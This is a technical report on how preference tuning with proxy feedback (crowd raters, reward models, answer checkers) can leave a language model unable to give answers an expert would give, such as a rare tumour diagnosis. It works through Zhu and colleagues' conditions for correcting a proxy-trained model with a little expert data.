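# When a Model Trained on Proxy Feedback Cannot Give the Answers an Expert Would

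## Proxy feedback, expert answers and what it means for an answer to be out of reach

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text. Developers then train it further on feedback about its answers, so that it responds to questions in the way people want. Ideally that feedback would come from experts in the subject, such as neurologists for questions about headaches or tax lawyers for questions about tax. Experts are few and expensive, so developers often use substitutes such as paid crowd raters, students, a second model that predicts the raters' judgements, or a program that compares a final number with an answer key. *Proxy feedback* is feedback from sources like these, which only approximate the expert. It is plentiful and often right, but where it errs in a consistent direction, the trained model may almost never give certain answers that an expert gives regularly,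 such as a rare diagnosis or the view of a minority. A *coverage gap* is a set of answers that the expert gives with non-negligible probability and the trained model gives with zero or almost zero probability.

The definition uses probabilities because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probability. It is thus a *policy*, a rule π that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y. Similarly, the *expert target* is the distribution of answers that the relevant expert would give to each prompt. It may cover several answers because one doctor is uncertain about a case that the prompt only partly describes, or because equally good doctors disagree.

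### A patient with morning headaches

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) compares a student doctor with an experienced one. Both see the same two patients, students in their twenties who complain of morning headaches. The student doctor attributes the pain to stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor notices that the pain follows lying down, knows that a tumour can cause this, and orders a test.

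For example, when a patient reports morning headaches, we can group all possible replies by the diagnosis they name. The probability of "tumour" is then the total probability of all replies that name a tumour.

| Diagnosis | Reference model | Expert | Expert ÷ reference | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension headache | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Migraine | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Medication overuse | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
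| Tumour | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 0 |

The figures are illustrative, not estimates of how common these conditions are. The *reference model* is the model when training on preferences begins. It can already name a tumour, but the expert does so ten times as often. The largest such ratio between two policies, here 10, is their *coverage ratio*, and a large value means poor coverage. The proxy raters, who could be medical students, find the tumour answer alarmist and give it zero.

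### How the raters' judgements reach the model

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later work follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The fine-tuned model became the reference model. The contractors then ranked four to nine of its answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The screening test for the job measured sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and the ability to spot harmful text, not knowledge of medicine or law. The contractors mostly judged answers to questions that other people had asked.

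To turn rankings into something a model can learn from, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that raters choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With the rewards in the table, raters choosing between a tension-headache answer and a tumour answer pick tension headache 73% of the time. They pick it over medication overuse 62% of the time and over migraine 50% of the time. These percentages depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding five points to every answer's reward would not change them.

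A *reward model* is a second network, usually a copy of the language model modified to output a single number. Developers train it to score answers so that the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. It can then score millions of answers that no rater will read. This puts two approximations between the expert and the trained model, because the reward model imitates raters who only approximate the expert. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting signal as at best a proxy for the true objective.

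Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the *KL penalty*. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler, after its inventors) measures how much two distributions differ, and it gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

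$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The reverse KL, which the objective above uses, averages over the answers of the model in training, while the forward KL averages over those of the reference model. (When forward KL is used to compare a model with a target such as the expert, it averages over the target's answers.) Suppose a model drops the tumour answer entirely and spreads its probability of 0.02 over the other diagnoses in proportion to their existing probabilities. The reverse KL from the reference model is then only about 0.02, but the forward KL is infinite, because the reference model sometimes gives an answer that the new model cannot. *Future-KL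 Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both penalties on a small model learning mathematics and got better results from the reverse one, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's choices more varied than was useful for mathematics. The forward penalty could well do better on a task with many acceptable answers.

In the headache example, the objective scores the reference model above one that answers like the expert. The reference model earns an average proxy reward of 0.94 and incurs no penalty. A model that reproduced the expert's distribution exactly would earn 0.75 and incur a penalty of 0.31β, so it would score lower than the reference model at every value of β. The highest-scoring policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward, so the tumour answer, which has the lowest reward of the four, gets the smallest factor.

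Developers can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the policy straight on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

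The DPO loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, DPO has the same ideal solution as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. DPO skips those two steps, but it still relies on raters, who have the same blind spots. In this report, *preference tuning* refers to both methods.

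For some tasks, a program can replace the raters. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, named this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. It keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with an answer key and half instructions that a program can check were followed. Most runs tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. A checker avoids fatigue and flattery, but it is still a proxy, since on the mathematics problems it compared only the final answer with the key and ignored the reasoning.

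Leading developers now combine these stages in more complex ways. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train several specialist models, often more than ten, and then distils them into one. The stages remain recognisable, and each specialist still learns from whatever feedback is plentiful in its field.

### What "cannot" can mean

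Saying that a model cannot give an answer can mean that the answer has zero probability, that its probability is too small for anyone to notice, or that the model gives it only when someone asks for it. These cases have different remedies, so we should distinguish them.

A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. At each step the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, so does every finite answer that the rules of generation permit. A model's *nominal support* is the set of answers with probability above zero, and for an ordinary softmax model it contains practically every answer, including nonsense. Preference tuning moves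 probability around within that set but does not shrink it as long as the scores stay finite.

Developers introduce zero probabilities when they modify the sampling. They may mask tokens, for example to force the output into a fixed format. More commonly, they truncate the list of candidates at each step, because thousands of tokens are each improbable but together likely enough to cause problems. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Some replacements for softmax, such as sparsemax, also produce zeros. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives sparsemax by replacing an entropy term with a quadratic one, which lets the probabilities of low-scoring tokens reach exactly zero.

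Top-p sampling can remove fairly likely tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) notes that a word with a probability of up to 1 − p may be dropped because the probabilities of other words already add up to p. After the words "My name", the early model GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96, so sampling with p = 0.95 would rule out "was" and every other continuation. The same happens to the patient with headaches if each diagnosis is treated as a single token. Tension headache, migraine and medication overuse add up to 0.98 in the reference model, so p = 0.95 reduces the tumour answer's probability to zero. All four diagnoses survive when the same setting is applied to the expert's distribution. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023) proved that cutting off tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every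 remaining token is possible in real text, but that the cut necessarily removes some possible tokens too. A zero of this sort is still the easiest gap to repair, because raising p to 0.99 restores the tumour answer to its original probability of 0.02 without retraining.

Much more often an answer is possible in principle and absent in practice. If a single sample contains the answer with probability s, then the chance that at least one of n independent samples contains it is

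$$1-(1-s)^n$$

| Probability s per sample | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the expert) | 20% | 89% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.02 (the reference model) | 2% | 18% | 87% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

At the expert's rate, 14 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the tumour answer at least once. The reference model needs 149. If training lowered the answer's probability to one in ten thousand, it would take nearly 30,000 samples, even though the nominal support would be unchanged. An *accessible answer* is therefore one that is likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues also fix the sampling settings when they compare models, because a truncation rule alone can change the result.

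By the same formula, a failed search can only put an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer. When none of 8,192 samples contains one, Wu and colleagues calculate a 95% upper bound of about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. This shows that the answer is rare, but not that it is impossible or even rarer than one in ten thousand. For a known piece of text, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a quicker method, computing the probability of that exact wording, however small, in a single pass through the network. But a diagnosis can be worded in a great many ways, so the probability of one wording may be far lower than the total.

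What counts as too rare also depends on who is affected. Jones and colleagues worry about dangerous outputs, which may not appear in a test of a few thousand queries but then appear when a deployed model handles billions. Even one such output may be too many. An expert answer, by contrast, helps only the people who receive it. If a million patients sent the headache prompt to a model that names a tumour once in ten thousand times, about 100 of them would hear of the possibility, against 200,000 if the expert replied. A patient normally reads one reply, so for that patient n is 1. Large values of n matter when a developer draws many samples and has a way to pick out the good one, as in further training.

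Some answers are absent by default but available on request. A model that tells a patient to rest may readily name a tumour when a physician asks which dangerous causes to exclude. The policy has a different distribution of answers for each prompt, and the gap exists only for the patient's. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model *steerable* if it faithfully takes on a perspective when told to, and *distributionally* pluralistic if its answers, without such an instruction, occur in the proportions found in some target population. Experiments can measure how far preference-tuned models can be steered back to the answers they omit. Successful steering shows that the model still has the knowledge, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair it but of little use to a patient who does not know what to ask.

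The *Roadmap* also describes *Overton pluralism*, in which a single response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. A reply that listed all four diagnoses and commented briefly on each would leave no gap, even if the model gave the same reply every time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) observes that preference-tuned models write longer answers than the models they started from, and examines whether some of the variety that used to appear across samples now appears within each answer. Any measurement of a coverage gap must therefore specify whether it counts only the main answer of a response or everything the response mentions.

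### Gaps, ordinary errors and harmless narrowing

A model can differ from the expert without having a coverage gap. For example, one faulty model might swap the expert's probabilities for the two most common diagnoses in the headache prompt, giving tension headache 0.25 and migraine 0.45, and otherwise match the expert. A second might move the tumour's 0.20 to tension headache and never mention a tumour. Both misplace exactly a fifth of the probability. A few dozen answers from the first model would almost certainly include all four diagnoses, so a competent judge could correct the proportions by favouring some over others. The judge could not recover the tumour diagnosis by choosing among the second model's answers, because none would contain it.

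Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that tells these cases apart. Their *coverage profile* is the share of the target's answers whose probability under the target is at least N times their probability under the model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim \text{target}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

For the model that confuses headaches, the profile is already zero at N = 2, because the expert's probability for an answer is never more than 1.8 times the model's. For the model that omits the tumour, the profile stays at 0.20 however large N becomes. The forward KL is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio, and a mean can hide extreme values. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage at times got worse.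 With many samples per problem, coverage also predicted better than KL divergence whether at least one sample would be correct.

Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the forward KL divided by log(N/e), for N of at least e (about 2.72). The forward KL between the expert and the reference model is 0.31, so at N = 10 the bound is 0.24, and the true value of Cov_N is 0.20. A small average difference therefore limits the size of a gap, but the difference tends to grow with the length of the answer, until the bound is uninformative. Computing either quantity also requires the expert's probabilities, which are almost never known outside a worked example.

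A model can also lose variety without losing anything an expert would say. Before preference tuning, a model gives many different answers to a sum, and all but one are wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about it, but nobody wants to hear it asserted in half of all replies. The main hypothesis of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* is that preference tuning removes only low-quality information. If that were true in general, tuning would narrow a model's answers without creating coverage gaps. The paper cautions that the argument from mathematics applies less clearly to the more open questions it studies.

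*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs that met a standard of quality, and found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid outputs than base models did. Near-duplicates became more common among the good outputs, but the number of good outputs rose by more than enough to compensate. This suggests that a drop in raw diversity is not always harmful. However, a count of distinct outputs doesn't show which valid answers were lost, and it can rise even when a particular answer disappears. If a model gained two new ways of describing a tension headache but no longer mentioned the tumour, its count would still rise by one.

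## When a little expert data can correct a proxy-trained model

Suppose medical students have compared 100,000 pairs of answers to patients' questions, and an experienced neurologist has compared 500. A model trained on both sets will mostly reflect the students' judgements, which outnumber the neurologist's by 200 to 1. A model trained only on the neurologist's set will miss what the students know, including most of basic medicine. Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to use both sets, and for conditions under which the students' comparisons reduce the number the neurologist must supply.

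In their set-up only the raters' rewards differ. Students and expert see prompts from the same source and compare answers that the same reference model wrote. Under the KL-penalised objective, each reward then has its own best policy:

$$\pi_{\text{exp}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\text{exp}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi_{\text{proxy}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

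More student comparisons bring a model closer to π_proxy, but even an unlimited number would not teach it the expert target, π_exp. Learning π_exp therefore requires some expert data, and the amount depends on what the two policies have in common.

### The four conditions

A *level set* of a policy is a group of prompts that all receive the same answer distribution. Zhu and colleagues require the expert and the proxy to have the same level sets:

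$$\pi_{\text{exp}}(\cdot\mid x_1)=\pi_{\text{exp}}(\cdot\mid x_2)\iff \pi_{\text{proxy}}(\cdot\mid x_1)=\pi_{\text{proxy}}(\cdot\mid x_2)$$

In the paper's example, both doctors put the two young patients with morning headaches in one group and a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain in another. They disagree only about what to tell each group. The student doctor advises the teacher to rest, eat well and exercise, while the experienced doctor orders a heart test.

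The *inclusion condition* concerns the advice itself. Write π(X) for the set of all answer distributions that a policy uses across all prompts X, which mathematicians call its image. The condition is

$$\pi_{\text{exp}}(X)\subseteq\pi_{\text{proxy}}(X)$$

If the expert uses an answer distribution for some prompt, the student must also use it for some prompt, even if for the wrong prompt. The student doctor may misjudge which patients need a tumour test, but must respond to at least one patient as the expert would to a patient who needs the test.

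The remaining two conditions are more technical. *Finite-dimensional encoding* means that a short list of numbers is enough to describe any answer distribution in use. This is far from automatic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of at most two tokens, an arbitrary distribution already takes about 2.5 billion numbers to write down, and the count grows exponentially with length. But few token sequences are sentences, and fewer still are medical advice. Formally, there must be a decoder φ that turns each point v of a bounded region V, a polytope with D + 1 corners in D dimensions, into its own answer distribution, such that

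$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(X)\subseteq\phi(V),\qquad \tfrac{1}{L_{\phi^{-1}}}\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert\le d\big(\phi(v_1),\phi(v_2)\big)\le L_\phi\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert$$

Similar codes then give similar distributions, and the reverse. The distance d is strict:

$$d(p,q)=\beta\,\max_y\left|\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right|$$

This is β times the logarithm of the coverage ratio between p and q, taken in whichever direction is larger. Two distributions are far apart if they assign very different probabilities to even one answer.

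*Lipschitz continuity* limits how abruptly the expert can depart from the student. For some constant L,

$$d\big(\pi_{\text{exp}}(\cdot\mid x_1),\pi_{\text{exp}}(\cdot\mid x_2)\big)\le L\,d\big(\pi_{\text{proxy}}(\cdot\mid x_1),\pi_{\text{proxy}}(\cdot\mid x_2)\big)$$

If the student's advice hardly changes from one patient to the next, the expert's must not change drastically. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a student who prescribes a slightly wrong dose of the right drug. The morning headache is a harder case. Suppose the student names a tumour with probability 0.010 for an ordinary headache and 0.012 for one that follows lying down, while the expert goes from 0.01 to 0.6. The student's distributions differ by 0.18β and the expert's by 4.1β, so L must be at least 22. The condition still holds, but L is large when expertise consists of seeing that a small detail should change the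 answer a lot, as it often does.

The slides that Zhu and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 list only three conditions. They drop the shared level sets condition because the Lipschitz inequality already implies the half of it that the argument uses. If the student gives two patients identical distributions, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so the expert must also treat them identically. The student may still distinguish between patients whom the expert treats identically.

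### Learning a small correction

Under these conditions Zhu and colleagues prove that the two policies can share nearly all their parts. Their Theorem 3 gives the factorisation

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}=\phi\circ\Theta\circ\tau,\qquad \pi_{\text{exp}}=\phi\circ\Theta\circ a\circ\tau$$

where each chain runs from right to left. The encoder τ reads the prompt and produces D + 1 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The linear map Θ uses the weights to average the corners of V, which gives a code, and the decoder φ turns the code into an answer distribution. The expert's policy has one extra part, the *adapter* a, which replaces the student's weights with the expert's.

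In the proof, inclusion and encoding guarantee that every distribution the expert uses has a code that the student's decoder can map back to it. Shared level sets guarantee that two patients with the same student code also have the same expert code, so a single rule can translate student codes into expert codes. Lipschitz continuity limits how sharply that rule can change between nearby codes, so the learner can infer something about neighbouring codes from a few examples.

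Training then has two stages. The developer first fits the encoder, linear map and decoder together on the students' comparisons, using the DPO loss. The developer then freezes all three and fits only the adapter on the expert's comparisons, with the same loss. Zhu and colleagues accept that a joint procedure might be more efficient, but they use two stages so that they can count the expert comparisons separately.

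This works perfectly in an example where the student believes that tumours cause the most severe headaches. The student names a tumour with probability 0.6 when the pain is severe and 0.02 when it follows lying down, and the expert swaps these two probabilities. The code needs only one number, t, which the decoder turns into a tumour probability of 0.02 + 0.58t. The encoder assigns t = 1 to severe pain and t = 0 to pain after lying down, so the correct adapter replaces t with 1 − t. The student gives the right replies to the wrong patients, and a small amount of expert data can correct this because the expert does not have to teach the model how to read symptoms or explain a scan.

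### How much expert data the theory asks for

Zhu and colleagues derive one bound on the number of expert comparisons for learning the adapter and another for learning the expert's policy without proxy data. Without logarithmic factors, and with the terms for the failure probability and the size of the rewards left out, they are

$$n_{\text{with}}\sim\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{96K\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D},\qquad n_{\text{without}}\sim\frac{D'}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{48KE'\sqrt{D'}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D'}$$

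Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the preference loss on the expert's sample and the loss on all such comparisons. K combines the Lipschitz constants and the size of Θ. D′ is the dimension of a general-purpose numerical representation of prompts, and Zhu and colleagues assume it is much larger than D. E′ is a constant that depends on that representation.

The difference lies in the exponents. With ε = 0.1 and both K and E′ set to 1, the first formula gives 96,000 comparisons for D = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for D = 5. The second gives about 6 × 10³⁴ for D′ = 10, and a real representation of prompts would have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nobody could collect that many comparisons, so the formulas can't be used to decide how many cases a neurologist should review, but they do suggest that the number needed grows much faster with D′ than with D.

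The two bounds do not prove that proxy data reduce the number of expert comparisons needed. Zhu and colleagues write both with Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, and introduce them with "we need", but the proofs show only that n comparisons suffice. They cover the set of candidate policies with a finite number of small balls and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, to the policy at the centre of each ball. They then add up the chances of failure and solve for the n that makes the total small enough. A better method without proxy data might need far fewer comparisons. Ruling that out would require a lower bound for learning without the proxy, meaning a family of problems on which every such method fails below some number of expert comparisons, and the paper does not give one.

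The comparison has two further limitations. The bound with proxy data assumes that the first stage recovered the encoder, linear map and decoder exactly, which Zhu and colleagues consider a reasonable approximation when student data are abundant. The learner without proxy data starts from a general-purpose representation of prompts, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a language model starts from one that may already separate headaches by cause. If pretraining provides a low-dimensional representation, D′ may not be much larger than D.

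The December 2024 version of the paper contains no experiments, but the ICML slides add a toy one. Each prompt is a list of five random numbers from a standard normal distribution, there are three possible answers, and the expert's policy depends on the prompt through a single number, so D = 1. The proxy's policy is a flattened version of the expert's, made by dividing the expert's log-probabilities by 5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. For example, when the expert gives the three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the proxy gives them 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The proxy already ranks the answers correctly for every prompt, so the adapter only has to sharpen the distributions.

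This tests whether the procedure works when the conditions hold by construction, and does not show whether they hold for medical students. Even here, inclusion over all conceivable prompts does not guarantee that the proxy's training data will contain the distributions that the expert needs. If the expert's log-probabilities are, up to rescaling, proportional to a weighted sum of the five inputs, the proxy uses every distribution that the expert uses, but for prompts five times as far from the centre. A distribution that the expert gives at one standard deviation appears in the proxy's policy at five, which a random prompt exceeds about once in 3.5 million draws.

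### When the inclusion condition fails

Suppose instead that the student in the relabelling example regards a tumour as too alarming to mention and never gives it a probability above 0.02, whatever the symptoms. The expert still gives it 0.6 when the headache follows lying down. After the developer trains the encoder and decoder on this student's comparisons and freezes them, the decoder can produce only distributions that give the tumour a probability of at most 0.02. The adapter can choose only among those distributions, so it cannot reproduce the expert's 0.6.

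We can calculate the smallest possible error. Let q be the probability that the adapted model gives to all replies naming a tumour. Merging the other diagnoses into one category can only lower the forward KL, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{exp}}\,\|\,\pi)\;\ge\;0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{q}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to q is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is negative for every q below 0.6. The error thus keeps falling as q rises, and the best the model can do is to set q to its maximum of 0.02:

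$$0.6\ln 30+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.98}\approx 2.04-0.36=1.68\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The model reaches this floor if it divides the remaining 0.98 among the other diagnoses in the expert's proportions. The floor is the same with five hundred expert comparisons as with five million, because all of them are used to train the adapter. The adapted model is no more likely to diagnose a tumour than the reference model was, so getting that diagnosis at least once with 95% probability still takes 149 samples, compared with 4 from this expert.

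In this case, the sample bound still guarantees that the loss on the expert's comparisons is close to the loss on all such comparisons, for every policy the adapter can produce. If none of those policies resembles the expert, both losses are high and the guarantee doesn't help. An average over all prompts can also hide the failure. If one prompt in a hundred describes a headache after lying down and the model is perfect on the others, the average forward KL is only 0.017 nats.

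This failure can occur even when the student rules nothing out. In the set-up of Zhu and colleagues, both policies multiply the same reference probabilities by an exponential of a reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that rewards between 0 and R keep the logarithm of the best policy's ratio to the reference model between −R/β and R/β. Neither policy can then give zero probability to an answer that the reference model might give, so their nominal supports are equal. In the headache example, the reference model names a tumour with probability 0.02. To raise this to 0.6, the expert's reward for the tumour must exceed the reward for the other diagnoses by 4.3β. With β = 0.1 that is 0.43 points, which corresponds to an expert who prefers the tumour answer in only 61% of comparisons. The student's reward for the tumour is never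 higher than its reward for the alternatives, so the student's probability of naming a tumour stays at 0.02 or below, and inclusion fails even though both policies can give that answer.

Inclusion can also fail when every individual answer is easy to get, since the condition applies to whole distributions. For example, an overconfident student might give one of the four diagnoses a probability of 0.9 for every patient and divide the rest equally, with each diagnosis favored for some patients. This student never produces the expert's distribution for the original headache prompt, which was 0.45, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20. The closest distribution it can produce puts 0.9 on tension headache and has a forward KL of 0.66 nats. The student is poorly calibrated but has no serious coverage gap, because no probability is off by more than a factor of 7.5 and 100 samples would have about a 90% chance of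 including all four diagnoses.

### What the decoder can produce beyond the student's replies

The floor of 1.68 nats depends on the assumption that the frozen decoder can produce only the distributions the student uses. Zhu and colleagues use such a decoder in Theorem 3, but their encoding condition allows φ(V) to be larger than that set, and a real decoder's range could well be larger. For example, a student might give one group of patients tension headache with probability 0.98 and another group migraine with probability 0.98, with tumour at 0.02 and the remaining diagnosis at one in a million in both groups. A decoder that averages the logarithms of these two distributions and rescales the result gives tumour a probability of 0.91, because it is the only diagnosis with an appreciable probability in both. An adapter could reach a tumour probability of 0.6 by choosing a code that no student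 comparison required.

Combining distributions in this way has some basis in how real language models behave. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) approximated a model's token scores for a target prompt by a weighted sum of its scores for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. Text they generated from the weighted sum continued the target prompt coherently. This makes it plausible that a decoder built on such scores can express distributions quite unlike those in its training data.

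The expert's policy may have a code even if inclusion fails, because the proof of the factorisation needs only the weaker condition that φ(V) contain the expert's distributions. Inclusion also gives us a reason to trust the decoder on those distributions. Two decoders can agree on every distribution the student uses but disagree on everything in between, and we can't determine which is right from the student's comparisons. For example, at the halfway point, one decoder might give the tumour a probability of 0.91 and the other 0.02. If the decoder is frozen, training on the expert's comparisons can't correct it.

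### How plausible the conditions are, and how one could test them

Zhu and colleagues consider shared level sets and inclusion reasonable assumptions for student doctors, whose basic training covers how to read a patient's complaint and what valid advice looks like. They do not expect crowd workers without medical knowledge to sort patients as a doctor would, and they rule out Lipschitz continuity for preferences gathered on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Yet preference data for general-purpose models have often come from such workers. The conditions are most useful for deciding whom to hire as raters.

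Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that even students group problems the way experts do. The classic study is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer) summarises its finding that novices sorted physics problems by surface features such as inclines and pendulums, while experts sorted them by principles such as energy conservation. Wolf and colleagues add that attempts to replicate the study frequently fail because the contrast depends heavily on the choice of problems. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* reports a less sharp difference. Novices relied mostly on surface features but could use deeper structure under certain conditions, and those who reasoned from principles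 grouped problems much as experts did.

A mismatch of this kind would harm the adapter only when the student merges cases that the expert separates. If a novice separates an incline problem from a pendulum problem when energy conservation solves both, the adapter can map both codes to the same reply. But if a student gives the same distribution for headaches after lying down and headaches after a day at a screen, both groups of patients have the same code, and the adapter must give them the same answer. With expert probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02 for a tumour and equally many patients in each group, the best compromise is 0.31 for everyone. The forward KL then averages at least 0.23 nats, again regardless of how much expert data the adapter is trained on. Medical students may merge cases less often than physics novices do, but these studies are not enough to tell.

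The evidence for a low-dimensional code is encouraging but indirect. Golowich and colleagues arranged models' scores in tables with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. For a wide range of current models, a few underlying factors approximated these tables well, and this structure emerged early in pretraining. However, the error fell gradually, as a power law, when they increased the number of factors from 5 to 500. No particular number stands out as the true D, which is a difficulty for a theory in which D is an exponent. Their main error measure was also an average KL divergence, whereas Zhu and colleagues measure distance by the worst single answer, so an approximation can do well on average and still get a rare diagnosis badly wrong.

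Inclusion is the hardest condition to verify, because it refers to the expert's distribution for every prompt. Estimating even one probability of 0.6 to within 0.1 takes about 90 independent expert answers to the same question. Finding a violation is easier. A developer can search a large set of prompts, including some written to invite the diagnosis, for the highest probability that the student-trained model gives to a tumour. If that maximum is only 0.02 while the neurologist regularly puts a tumour first, inclusion fails. Another warning sign is that the error on held-out expert cases stops falling as the expert data grow, though this plateau would be hard to notice if the neurologist put a tumour first in only one in a hundred of those cases. The developer could then unfreeze the decoder. If the error starts falling again, the decoder was at least part of the problem.

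### Other ways for imperfect feedback to help

In their published abstract, Zhu and colleagues describe the conditions as sufficient, and their paper does not show that the conditions are necessary. Huang and colleagues reach a positive result without any inclusion condition. Their learner has several imperfect reward models of unknown quality and collects human comparisons during training. It uses whichever reward model's policy seems to earn the highest value under the human raters' reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. They tested a simplified version by training T5, an older Google language model, to write summaries.

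Their argument rests on how well a borrowed policy π covers the best policy π*, as measured by the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over the answers of π*. With J for the penalised value and rewards between 0 and R, they prove

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]\;\le\;1+\kappa\!\left(e^{2R/\beta}\right)\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(z)=\frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\ln z}$$

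with the left-hand side also averaged over prompts. A policy of nearly optimal value must therefore cover the optimal one reasonably well. How much this promises depends on the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 1, κ is about 9, and a policy that falls short by 0.1 has a coverage figure below 2. With β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and a shortfall of 0.001 allows a figure of nearly 5 million. For the weak penalties common in practice, the guarantee is almost empty.

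The approach nevertheless treats the reluctant student very differently. If the student gives a tumour a probability of 0.02 and the expert gives it 0.6, the coverage figure is about 18. An offline result that Huang and colleagues build on bounds the error by a multiple of this figure divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the guarantee from perfectly matched data therefore takes about 330 times as many expert comparisons, roughly the square of the coverage figure. The error bound still continues to fall with more data, because the learner can change the whole policy. In the two-stage procedure, the frozen decoder reduces the amount of expert data needed when the student's repertoire is adequate, but it also creates the error floor when the repertoire is too small. Later methods that add expert-written answers or train the whole model on expert data avoid the floor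 but lose some of this data efficiency.

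## How preference data leave expert answers unjudged

The student and the neurologist from the previous section compared answers that a reference model had written. Raters can only compare the answers they are shown, so if the model rarely writes the expert's answer, few raters see it.

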